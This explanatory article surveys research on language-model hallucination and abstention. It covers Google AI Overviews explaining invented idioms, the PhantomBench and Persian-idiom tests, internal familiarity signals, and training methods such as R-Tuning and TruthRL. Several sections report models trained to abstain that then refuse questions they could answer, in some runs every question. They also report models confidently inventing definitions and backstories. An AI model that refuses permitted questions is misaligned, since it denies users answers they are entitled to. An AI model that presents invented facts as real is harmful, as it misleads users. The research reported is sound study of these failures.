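Artificial Analysis has also added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a widely watched overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the current index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. These weights discourage some guesses. If a model has 60 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions out of 100, replacing an abstention with a guess raises its expected index score only if the guess is at least about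 65% likely to be right.

Most of the index still offers no reward for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% and gives a point only for a correct answer. The science and terminal-based coding tests are also pass-or-fail. Outside the index, the company's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to otherwise successful work that contains a serious confabulation, but such work still scores no lower than an honest admission that the model couldn't do the task.

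No major benchmark appears to have adopted the newest part of the proposal, which is to state a numerical penalty in each question. AA-Omniscience comes closest. Its instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

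## Asking models about words and idioms that do not exist

In April 2025, people discovered that they could invent a saying, type it into Google followed by "meaning", and get an explanation. The best-known invention was "you can't lick a badger twice". Google's AI Overview, the automatic answer above the search results, gave its meaning as you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* calls this a logical attempt to explain an idiom that doesn't exist. When the programmer Simon Willison typed in "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", the Overview treated it as a saying about how someone harmless and well-intentioned can't stop a large, destructive event.

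Both explanations are plausible readings of the words, and most readers would understand the badger line the same way if a farmer said it in a novel. The mistake was to present a guess about what the words could mean as a report of what people mean by them. Laptop Mag's *Google's AI Overview is hallucinating again, this time with hilarious fake idioms* describes a worse version of this mistake, in which the Overviews supplied backstories as well as meanings for invented idioms such as "a salamander can't laugh in the rain". A reader can compare a meaning with the words, but can't use the words to check a backstory, and these backstories described events that never happened.

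Google's own search had already found evidence that the sayings were not real. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes a results page that showed both an explanation of an invented idiom and a notice that nothing matched the exact phrase.

Google replied that when people search for nonsense or ask a question with a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant results in the available web content. It called topics with little relevant content "data voids" and said it had made changes to stop Overviews from appearing for them. It had given a similar explanation in 2024, in Google's *AI Overviews*, after a bad answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" That question has an obvious answer, even though few web pages discuss it seriously. With an invented idiom, the lack of pages is the best evidence about the answer. A lexicographer who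 searched billions of pages for a supposedly common saying and found no examples would conclude that it probably wasn't one.

### What AI Overviews do now

The Overviews still appear for searches that match nothing. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reports that in October one responded to a string of random letters by suggesting "a typo or random keyboard input" and asking what the user needed. This abstention is sensible, but random letters are an easy test because they don't suggest any meaning. The badger saying is harder because it is grammatical and sounds like real advice.

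AI Overviews can also respond to a searched phrase as if it were a message. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed to flirt with them. A month earlier, searches for words such as "ignore" and "remember" had produced confused replies.

Google's answers to ordinary factual questions seem to have improved. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a test in which the Overviews answered 85% of SimpleQA questions correctly with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that the testers used one AI model to grade another. Every SimpleQA question is also supposed to have an answer, so the test can't measure how often the Overviews explain things that don't exist. No published test from 2026 appears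 to have repeated the idiom experiment on a large scale.

### Building 62,411 things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented names. Since the things don't exist, any information a model gives about them is false. A tester therefore doesn't need an answer key, which is hard to get for obscure subjects.

A program built the invented terms from lists of real terms in medicine, science and law. It split words at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the beginning of one to the end of another. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term with real or invented words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". Other results include "levamisole dermatitis", "contempt bonis" and "Clutterine", which sounds like a drug.

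To make names of events, creative works and places, the program combined a common pattern with a less common word or phrase, such as "Battle for" with "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen left out people's names to protect privacy.

Some of these combinations turned out to exist. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, capitalized four different ways, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books, academic papers and code. They threw out any that appeared even once, which removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates, or 28%. They then thinned out names that used the same pattern too often.

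A term can be missing from Dolma and still be real, especially if somebody coined it after 2023, when the collection ends. Jung and Gonen therefore checked 2,260 of the terms and names again, using a Gemini model with Google Search. The model flagged 104 of them, or 4.6%, as existing. They also searched Dolma for variants with the same meaning and found some for 156 terms and names. Excluding either group changed no model's results by more than 1.7 percentage points.

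Two fluent English speakers rated a sample for how well formed and how specific the items seemed. Their ratings showed no significant difference between invented terms and rare real ones, though the two raters hardly agreed on how well formed the terms were. They rated the invented names as less specific than real ones, so a model might sometimes have had a clue that a name wasn't real.

Jung and Gonen asked 23 models about these items. They gave the full test to six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and used smaller selections for most of the 23. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention. A reply counted as one if it expressed uncertainty, questioned the premise, asked for context or answered a corrected question. On 120 replies that four people had also labelled, Gemini's labels agreed with the people's about as well as any one person's labels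 agreed with the others'.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

When Jung and Gonen asked the six models directly whether an invented item existed, the models wrongly said it did 16.2% of the time on average. When asked what it meant, they explained it 33.4% of the time. All six models did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about existence. Without Gemma 3 12B, the averages would drop to about 10% and 23%.

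Asking "What does it mean?" presupposes that the expression has a meaning, as does searching for a saying followed by "meaning". For 1,060 invented terms, the table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered instead of abstaining.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
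| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 4.1% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 54.8% and gave a place for 72.7%. It must therefore have both rejected and defined at least half the terms, depending on the question. The question about meaning often failed to elicit whatever the model had learned about which terms are real.

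The low percentages for dates don't always mean that the model rejected the term. In a finer classification of the replies, Jung and Gonen count a model as abstaining when it treats the term as real but says that the term has no particular date. A user who got that reply could still think the term is real.

For a selection of terms, they also asked about etymology, applications and related concepts. The etymology prompts included a question about why people had chosen the name and a request for a timeline from the word's earliest known roots. Models confabulated more on these three types of question than on questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest this is because a question about a date or place needs a narrow, specific answer, while many different etymologies would sound plausible.

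Building the words from fragments probably makes their etymologies especially easy to invent. A model asked about "entermolecule" can correctly connect the first part with the Greek word for "intestine" and the second with "molecule". It would go wrong only if it added that scientists had coined the word for some purpose. In fact, a program joined the two fragments for a test. A careful reply could analyse the parts and add that the whole word doesn't seem to be in use. The judge's instructions allow such a guess if it is cautious enough.

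Larger models weren't always better at abstaining. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. For invented names, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a place 16% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43%. Llama 3.3 70B explained almost twice as many invented terms as Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons involve only a few models, and the two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause.

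Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. Averaged over the four basic questions, MedGemma 4B answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90% for the general model it came from. But BioMistral 7B did worse than its general counterpart, answering 76% against 67%. On invented legal terms, the specialist SaulLM 7B answered 90% and the general Mistral model 64%, so a lawyer using the specialist model would have got more false definitions.

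The effect of longer reasoning is harder to judge. GPT-OSS 20B gave a place for 73% of the invented terms with its reasoning set to low, and 44% with it set to medium. But at medium it ran out of space on most of these questions and finished only a quarter of its replies. The 44% excludes the unfinished replies, which may have been the hardest cases.

Jung and Gonen also tested newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, and concluded that even leading models fail to abstain when a question wrongly presumes that something exists. But their full results are for small models, so it would be a mistake to apply the 33.4% to the strongest chatbots.

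### The same idiom, real and fake

Asking a model directly whether an expression exists doesn't always give a stable answer either. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 invented Persian idioms. Some changed one word of a real saying, so that "the moon won't stay behind the clouds" became a saying about the sun. Others reversed a real saying's meaning, as in "a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy". The rest copied the structure of Persian proverbs or used familiar figures and customs from them.

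The models judged each idiom twice, once when asked whether it was real and once when asked whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the invented idioms as real with one wording and 63% with the other. Its answers were consistent for only 38.5% of the idioms, and for the rest it said "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. GPT-4.1 accepted 7.5% and 21.5%, and its answers were consistent 86% of the time.

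The paper's main text and appendix differ on which wording produced which results, so it isn't clear whether "Is this real?" or "Is this fake?" was the safer question. The difference between the two sets of results is the same size either way.

A model could also reject idioms that other people made up and still invent its own. Qwen3-235B accepted 4.5% or 37% of the fake idioms, depending on the wording. But when Hosseini and colleagues gave it a meaning and asked for a Persian idiom that expressed it, 69.5% of its replies were invented or merely literal phrases. GPT-4.1 supplied a correct idiom 60.5% of the time and a non-existent one 20.5% of the time.

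For a dictionary user, a model that invents an idiom may be worse than one that explains a fake idiom. Someone who types in a made-up saying usually knows it is made up, but a language learner who asks for a Persian proverb has no reason to suspect that the reply isn't one. Many of the invented idioms in this study look authentic enough that native speakers had to check them.

### Abstentions that still mislead

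A reply can decline to explain an invented term and still contain a falsehood. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found 23 that made specific claims about related subjects. Of these, 11 (17.2% of the 64) contained something false or non-existent. For example, a model might correctly reject an invented disease and then suggest a real one with the wrong symptoms. The sample is small, but it shows why a count of abstentions can overstate how reliable a model is. Jung and Gonen's main results don't include these errors.

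Some models abstained on invented items partly because they abstained often in general. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the best results on invented items, but they also declined relatively often when asked about real, common ones. A dictionary with the same tendency might leave out "density" as well as "dord", a false entry discussed below. An evaluation that used only invented words would give the highest score to a model that rejected every word, so evaluations need to include real words too.

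The real words in such a test should include rare ones. If a tester mixed invented words only with common ones like "friar" and "dog", a model could score well by accepting words it had seen many times and rejecting all the others. That model would then tell a user that "chiollagh", the Manx word for a fireplace, doesn't exist.

### Invented terms and rare ones

Jung and Gonen wanted to know whether invented terms could stand in for real terms that a model had rarely seen. They cite earlier studies, including Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and Mallen and colleagues (2023), for the finding that models are more likely to confabulate about a concept the rarer it is in their training data. The theory of one-off facts implies something similar. But measuring this requires correct answers to thousands of obscure questions, which few people may know.

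Jung and Gonen selected rare items that appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma and common ones that appeared at least 500 times. They then compared how often eight models abstained on invented, rare and common items, separating terms from names and each of the four basic questions, which gave 64 combinations. Across these combinations, the correlation between abstention rates on invented and rare items was 0.755, while the correlation between rates on invented and common items was only 0.322. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would be none.

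The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare items, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a misspelling. On common items, they more often treated the item as real and said the question about a date or place didn't apply.

This is good evidence that testers can use invented terms to find which models and questions are risky when the term is rare. It doesn't show how many answers about rare terms are false, because Jung and Gonen measured only whether the models answered, and an answer about a real term may be right. Suppose a model answered half the questions about invented terms and half the questions about rare ones. All its answers about the invented terms would be false, but perhaps only half its answers about the rare terms would be.

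Invented terms also cannot test whether a model knows that a real word's origin is uncertain. A model could score perfectly on PhantomBench and recognize "heifer" as a real word, yet still confidently derive it from "high-stepper", even though scholars disagree about its origin.

Web search often helps with invented terms. Jung and Gonen noticed that recent versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often searched the web before answering, found no matches and abstained. They expect search to help less with rare terms, because the model may misuse the few pages it finds, and with languages that have less material online, where a search for a real word may return nothing. Some hospitals and government agencies can't let a model search the web, for privacy or security reasons. Search results also aren't enough if the system ignores what they imply, as the badger episode showed.

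### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model's internal activity often differs between facts it has and facts it lacks, as Aijaz and colleagues found with Arabic Wikipedia. Some researchers have looked for signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and tested whether those signals affect the decision to answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied small Gemma 2 and Llama models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each signal, they calculated

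separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

A score near 1 would mean that a signal was active for almost all known names and almost no unknown ones. Reversing the subtraction finds signals that are active mainly for unknown names. The best signals worked for all four types of name and appeared in the model's middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one signal was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

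These last examples resemble the Persian idioms with one changed word. They suggest that a model can detect a small change to a name it has learned well, even when every word in the new version is familiar.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the signals to see whether the model's answers would change. When they strengthened the signal for unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. When they strengthened the signal for familiar names, the model gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to discuss before. They also altered random signals for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

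They had found the signals in the version of the model that only predicts text, but the signals also controlled refusals in the chat version. Later training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that leads it to say it lacks enough information. A familiar name activates a competing signal that turns this circuit off. The model answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

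A model can make errors without any interference when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiar name turns off the default refusal, and the model then makes up the facts. Something similar may happen with a term such as "levamisole dermatitis", which combines a real drug with a real type of skin condition. But neither study tested invented terms of this kind, and familiar parts may not affect a model the way a familiar name does.

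Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at questions that can't be answered for other reasons, such as a missing document or an unknown future event. They studied ten models just before each began its reply. Every possible first word or word fragment has a score at that point, and a higher score makes it more likely. They calculated

margin = highest score for a start that leads to an answer − highest score for a start that leads to an abstention.

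A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer 97.6% of the time. On unanswerable questions, it was zero or more 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues gave each part of a model an adjustable switch to find out which parts affect the margin. They set the switches to improve the model's choices, then applied pressure to turn them all on, and then to turn them all off. The parts that resisted one of these pressures mattered to the choice, and they made up about 5% of a typical model. Those that pushed the model towards answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that pushed it towards abstaining. On questions that the models answered wrongly, the later parts were too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had already built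 up.

Strengthening the parts that favour abstention reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. It worked better to feed the signals into a small separate classifier, which cut unnecessary abstentions to 12.7% and made the right choice 81.4% of the time.

The two kinds of part don't have entirely separate roles, despite their names. Removing the parts that favour answering changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, when it should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues think these parts also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

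In Anthropic's account, Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, while in this one, the ten models build up an early preference for answering. Both accounts could still be right, because the models, methods and questions all differed. A model can recognize an unknown name as unfamiliar from the name alone, whereas a question about a missing document contains familiar words and looks like any other question until the model compares it with the text. A question about a made-up idiom may be more like the second case, because "badger", "lick" and "twice" are all ordinary words.

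### How "dord" got into the dictionary

Like AI models, lexicographers can mistakenly define words that do not exist. In 1886 the etymologist Walter Skeat proposed the name "ghost words" for words that had never been in real use and existed only because of errors by printers, scribes or editors. If A. Brown's theory about *heahfore*, the Old English form of "heifer", is right, it is a ghost word.

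The most famous example is "dord", which appeared in the 1934 edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary* with the meaning "density". Philip Gove, a later editor of the dictionary, explained the error in *American Speech* in 1954. In 1931 the chemistry editor had submitted a slip with the words "D or d", to show that either letter could be an abbreviation for density. The slip ended up among those for ordinary words, and somebody read it as "dord". The staff added a part of speech and a pronunciation, and nobody caught the mistake before printing.

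Dictionary editors normally start with examples of a word in use, define the word from those examples, and then look for its origin. They would have rejected "dord" at the first step, because nobody had ever used it. But the slip came from a specialist, and everyone who worked on it afterwards dealt with a question that assumed the word was real, such as how to pronounce it.

In 1939 an editor noticed that "dord" had no etymology and looked into it. If someone had filled the blank by guessing that the word came from Latin *densus*, "dense", with some irregular change in the consonants, the entry would have looked complete and the mistake might have lasted longer. A model that supplies an etymology for every word removes the kind of gap that led the editor to check.

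A developer could follow the editors' usual order by having a model decide whether a term exists before it answers other questions about it. For GPT-OSS 20B, this would have blocked about 96% of the invented terms, even though the model explained more than half of them when asked what they meant. Nobody appears to have tested this on PhantomBench, and the check would also block some real but rare words. The results for Persian idioms suggest that the outcome could depend on the wording of the question.

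Searching for the word in a large collection of text would be a more reliable check than asking the model, but counting matches isn't enough. "Dord" would pass because many books and websites tell the story of the mistake. An editor would read the matches and see that they all discuss the word and none use it to mean "density". A rule that required many examples would also reject real words such as *docga*, the ancestor of "dog", which appears only four times in surviving Old English writing.

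Invented examples also stop being unknown once people write about them. "You can't lick a badger twice" now appears in news reports, along with the meaning Google's Overview gave it, so a good answer today would be that somebody made it up in 2025 to see what Google would do. PhantomBench's terms could also stop being unknown if they enter training data, which is why Jung and Gonen designed their program to generate new ones.

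## Training language models to say "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train a model to answer questions by giving it examples. If every example contains an answer, the model learns to give one even when it lacks the facts. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) suggested adding examples in which the model says it is unsure. Later researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and gets a score for each. Both approaches can cut errors sharply, but many of the trained models also decline questions they could have answered, especially on subjects outside their training.

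### R-Tuning and its labels

R-Tuning first asks the model every question in a training set and compares its answers with the correct ones. Questions the model gets right go into a "certain" set, and questions it gets wrong go into an "uncertain" set. R-Tuning then trains the model on both sets. Each example contains a question, its correct answer, and a prompt asking whether the model is sure that it answered accurately, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

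Zhang and colleagues applied this to three early open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on questions that should not be answered because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. The models trained this way refused 87% to 99% of these questions. Models trained in the ordinary way on the same data refused 1% to 35%, although the prompt allowed them to refuse.

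A high refusal rate is only useful if the model still answers the questions it can answer correctly. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank factual questions. The model's accuracy on new questions of the same type fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. The drop was larger on other kinds of questions, from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge set, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. The other TriviaQA scores imply that most of the correct answers lost there became abstentions rather than errors.

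In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found an even larger loss with a version of R-Tuning that they used as a comparison for their own method. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, whereas the original model got 83.0% right.

One weakness of this method is that its labels record what one model knew at one time, so a different model needs its own. Even for the same model, a single answer may be right by luck or wrong by accident. Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling 256 answers to each question and using "I don't know" as the correct reply only if all 256 were wrong. But the label still describes the model before training. If training then helps the model find the answer, the old label teaches it to decline a question it can now answer.

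### Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Most of these studies use a type of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to the same question and a grader scores each one. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Usually, the grader gives one score for a correct reply and a lower one for everything else. Wei and colleagues instead gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

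Suppose a model replies to a question twice, once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know". If only correct replies earn credit, both score the same, so the model doesn't learn which is better. If correct answers instead score 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, the abstention is above the average of −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If one reply is correct and the other is an abstention, the average is 0.5, and abstaining becomes less likely. This scoring makes abstention more likely when a group of replies contains more wrong answers than correct ones. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer, because its latest replies show how well it can currently answer each one.

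Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when the model also received documents from a search:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
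| Reinforcement learning, two scores | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-score version produced the most correct answers and almost never abstained. The three-score version was 3.7 percentage points less accurate but made about half as many errors. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

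Without the documents, Llama's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 38.7%, while its error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.3%. The training also transferred better than R-Tuning. On the school mathematics problems, the model got 84.6% right and abstained on only 2.7%. But Qwen's average accuracy on four sets of factual questions, without documents, fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

The team also tried combining the two approaches by giving +1 for an abstention on any question that the model had failed 256 times before training. This lowered Llama's average net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

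They concluded that 0 was the best score for an abstention because it gave a higher net score than −0.5 or +0.5. This result is partly built into the measure, which also counts an abstention as 0. Scoring abstentions at +0.5 reduced errors to 15.8% and correct answers to about 50.5%. A user would prefer the +0.5 model if one error outweighed more than about 1.7 correct answers.

### Setting the penalty for an error

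Mohamadi and colleagues let the developer choose this trade-off. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains the model with the scores from Chow's rule, so a higher penalty for errors should make the model abstain more. They trained a separate model for each penalty.

They first used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one point in training, but on only about 10% of them by the end. With a penalty of 20, it came to abstain on every puzzle and never recovered.

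A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a smoother trade-off on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. With no penalty, it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34.4% of the problems and got only about 63% right.

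Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. Training with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties used to train the single model, worked slightly better. The single model seems to have treated the changing penalties partly as noise.

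A system can also combine the separate models by querying the most cautious one first and moving to the next only if it abstains. On MATH, a chain of five models got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, but 10.0% of its final answers were wrong. Leaving out the last model, which had no penalty for errors, reduced that share to 6.9% and left 4.6% of the problems unanswered.

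In January 2026, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the score for abstaining, with a correct answer fixed at +1 and a wrong one at −1. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on about 8,000 questions. The table shows results on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, as percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

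| Score for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, "I don't know" allowed | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

An abstention score of 0.3 cut Qwen's errors by more than half but made Granite abstain on every question. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate scores reduce errors without badly hurting accuracy, but their results for Qwen give this limited support. If each error cancels one correct answer, the untrained Qwen had a net score of 38.1, and no trained version scored higher. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

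### Too few abstentions to learn from, or too many

On MATH, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, and never did after training with an abstention score of −0.25. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a reply that the model sometimes gives, so a model that never abstains can't learn to abstain this way.

Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on MedMCQA examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on MATH, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They also tried replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. This version did worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, although the method should have taught it more about its own limits. The researchers suggest that this was because about 60% of the model's replies were "I don't know" after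 the first stage, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

The opposite failure is a model that abstains almost every time. Nearly all its replies to a question then get the same score, so there is little difference between them to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome comes to dominate, even a bad one. In one of their runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem, although a correct answer would have scored higher.

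Their method, GracefulRL, changes what training tries to maximize. For each question, it uses

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of a correct answer) + *c* × log(1 − probability of an error),

where *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm makes small probabilities matter a lot. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% improves the first term as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore still has a strong reason to start again. With this method, the same small model got 21% of its training problems right and abstained on 58%.

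Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong. A single model can learn to adjust its caution, then, although the one Mohamadi and colleagues trained barely did. The new objective may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different models and problems.

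Caution doesn't always mean fewer correct answers. When Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper and gave it partial credit when it avoided mines but didn't finish the game, it won more games (77.4%, up from 67.4%) and hit fewer mines (6.0%, down from 17.0%). They suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to win.

Terven and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of the method, using three random starting points for each. No version was reliably better than the others, because their ranking changed with the starting point. One possible obstacle they identify is that their scoring subtracts the same amount from every answer, right or wrong, and that amount grows with the confidence threshold. If every reply in a group is an answer rather than "I don't know", subtracting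 the group's average score cancels the change, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group.

Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector on 8,000 examples to judge its answers worked better. On new trivia questions, the selector let through 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The calibrated confidence filter from the same study let through fewer answers, and a larger share of them were wrong. But on NQ-Open, where the filter also failed, the selector let through 9.5% of the answers, and 43.0% of those were wrong, which scored worse than never answering.

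### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a numerical confidence instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared part is the Brier score for a single answer.

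Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about where "shyster" comes from. If it gives its confidence as 60%, the reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an expected reward of 0.36. At 100% confidence, the reward is 1 or −1, and the expected reward falls to 0.20. At 30% confidence, the expected reward is 0.27. The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence matches the model's real chance of being right.

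When a model trained with RLCR states a confidence equal to its chance of being right, its expected reward is the square of that chance, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would earn nothing under RLCR.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model trained with RLCR got 62.1% of the test questions right, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning (63.0%). The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with the ordinary method. After ordinary training, the model's confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong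 ones.

On six other sets of questions, RLCR was again better calibrated, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 points. A system that answered only when the model stated at least 80% confidence could therefore make far more errors than expected on a new subject.

The study reports no abstention rates because the model always answers. To make it abstain, a developer has to add a threshold, which is easy to change after training. Two later teams compared this approach with training a model to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a version of RLCR with a threshold did as well as their own method when errors were not penalized, but worse when they were. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a lower error rate on mathematics problems.

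### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

Developers train most reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention. It combines 20 question sets, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some of these have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

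The 2025 paper "AbstentionBench" compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, the subject of much of their training. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often made it up. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention got worse or stayed the same.

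A test of the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released copies from several stages of training, also suggests that the reward is the cause. Abstention generally improved after the models learned from examples and human preferences, but got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

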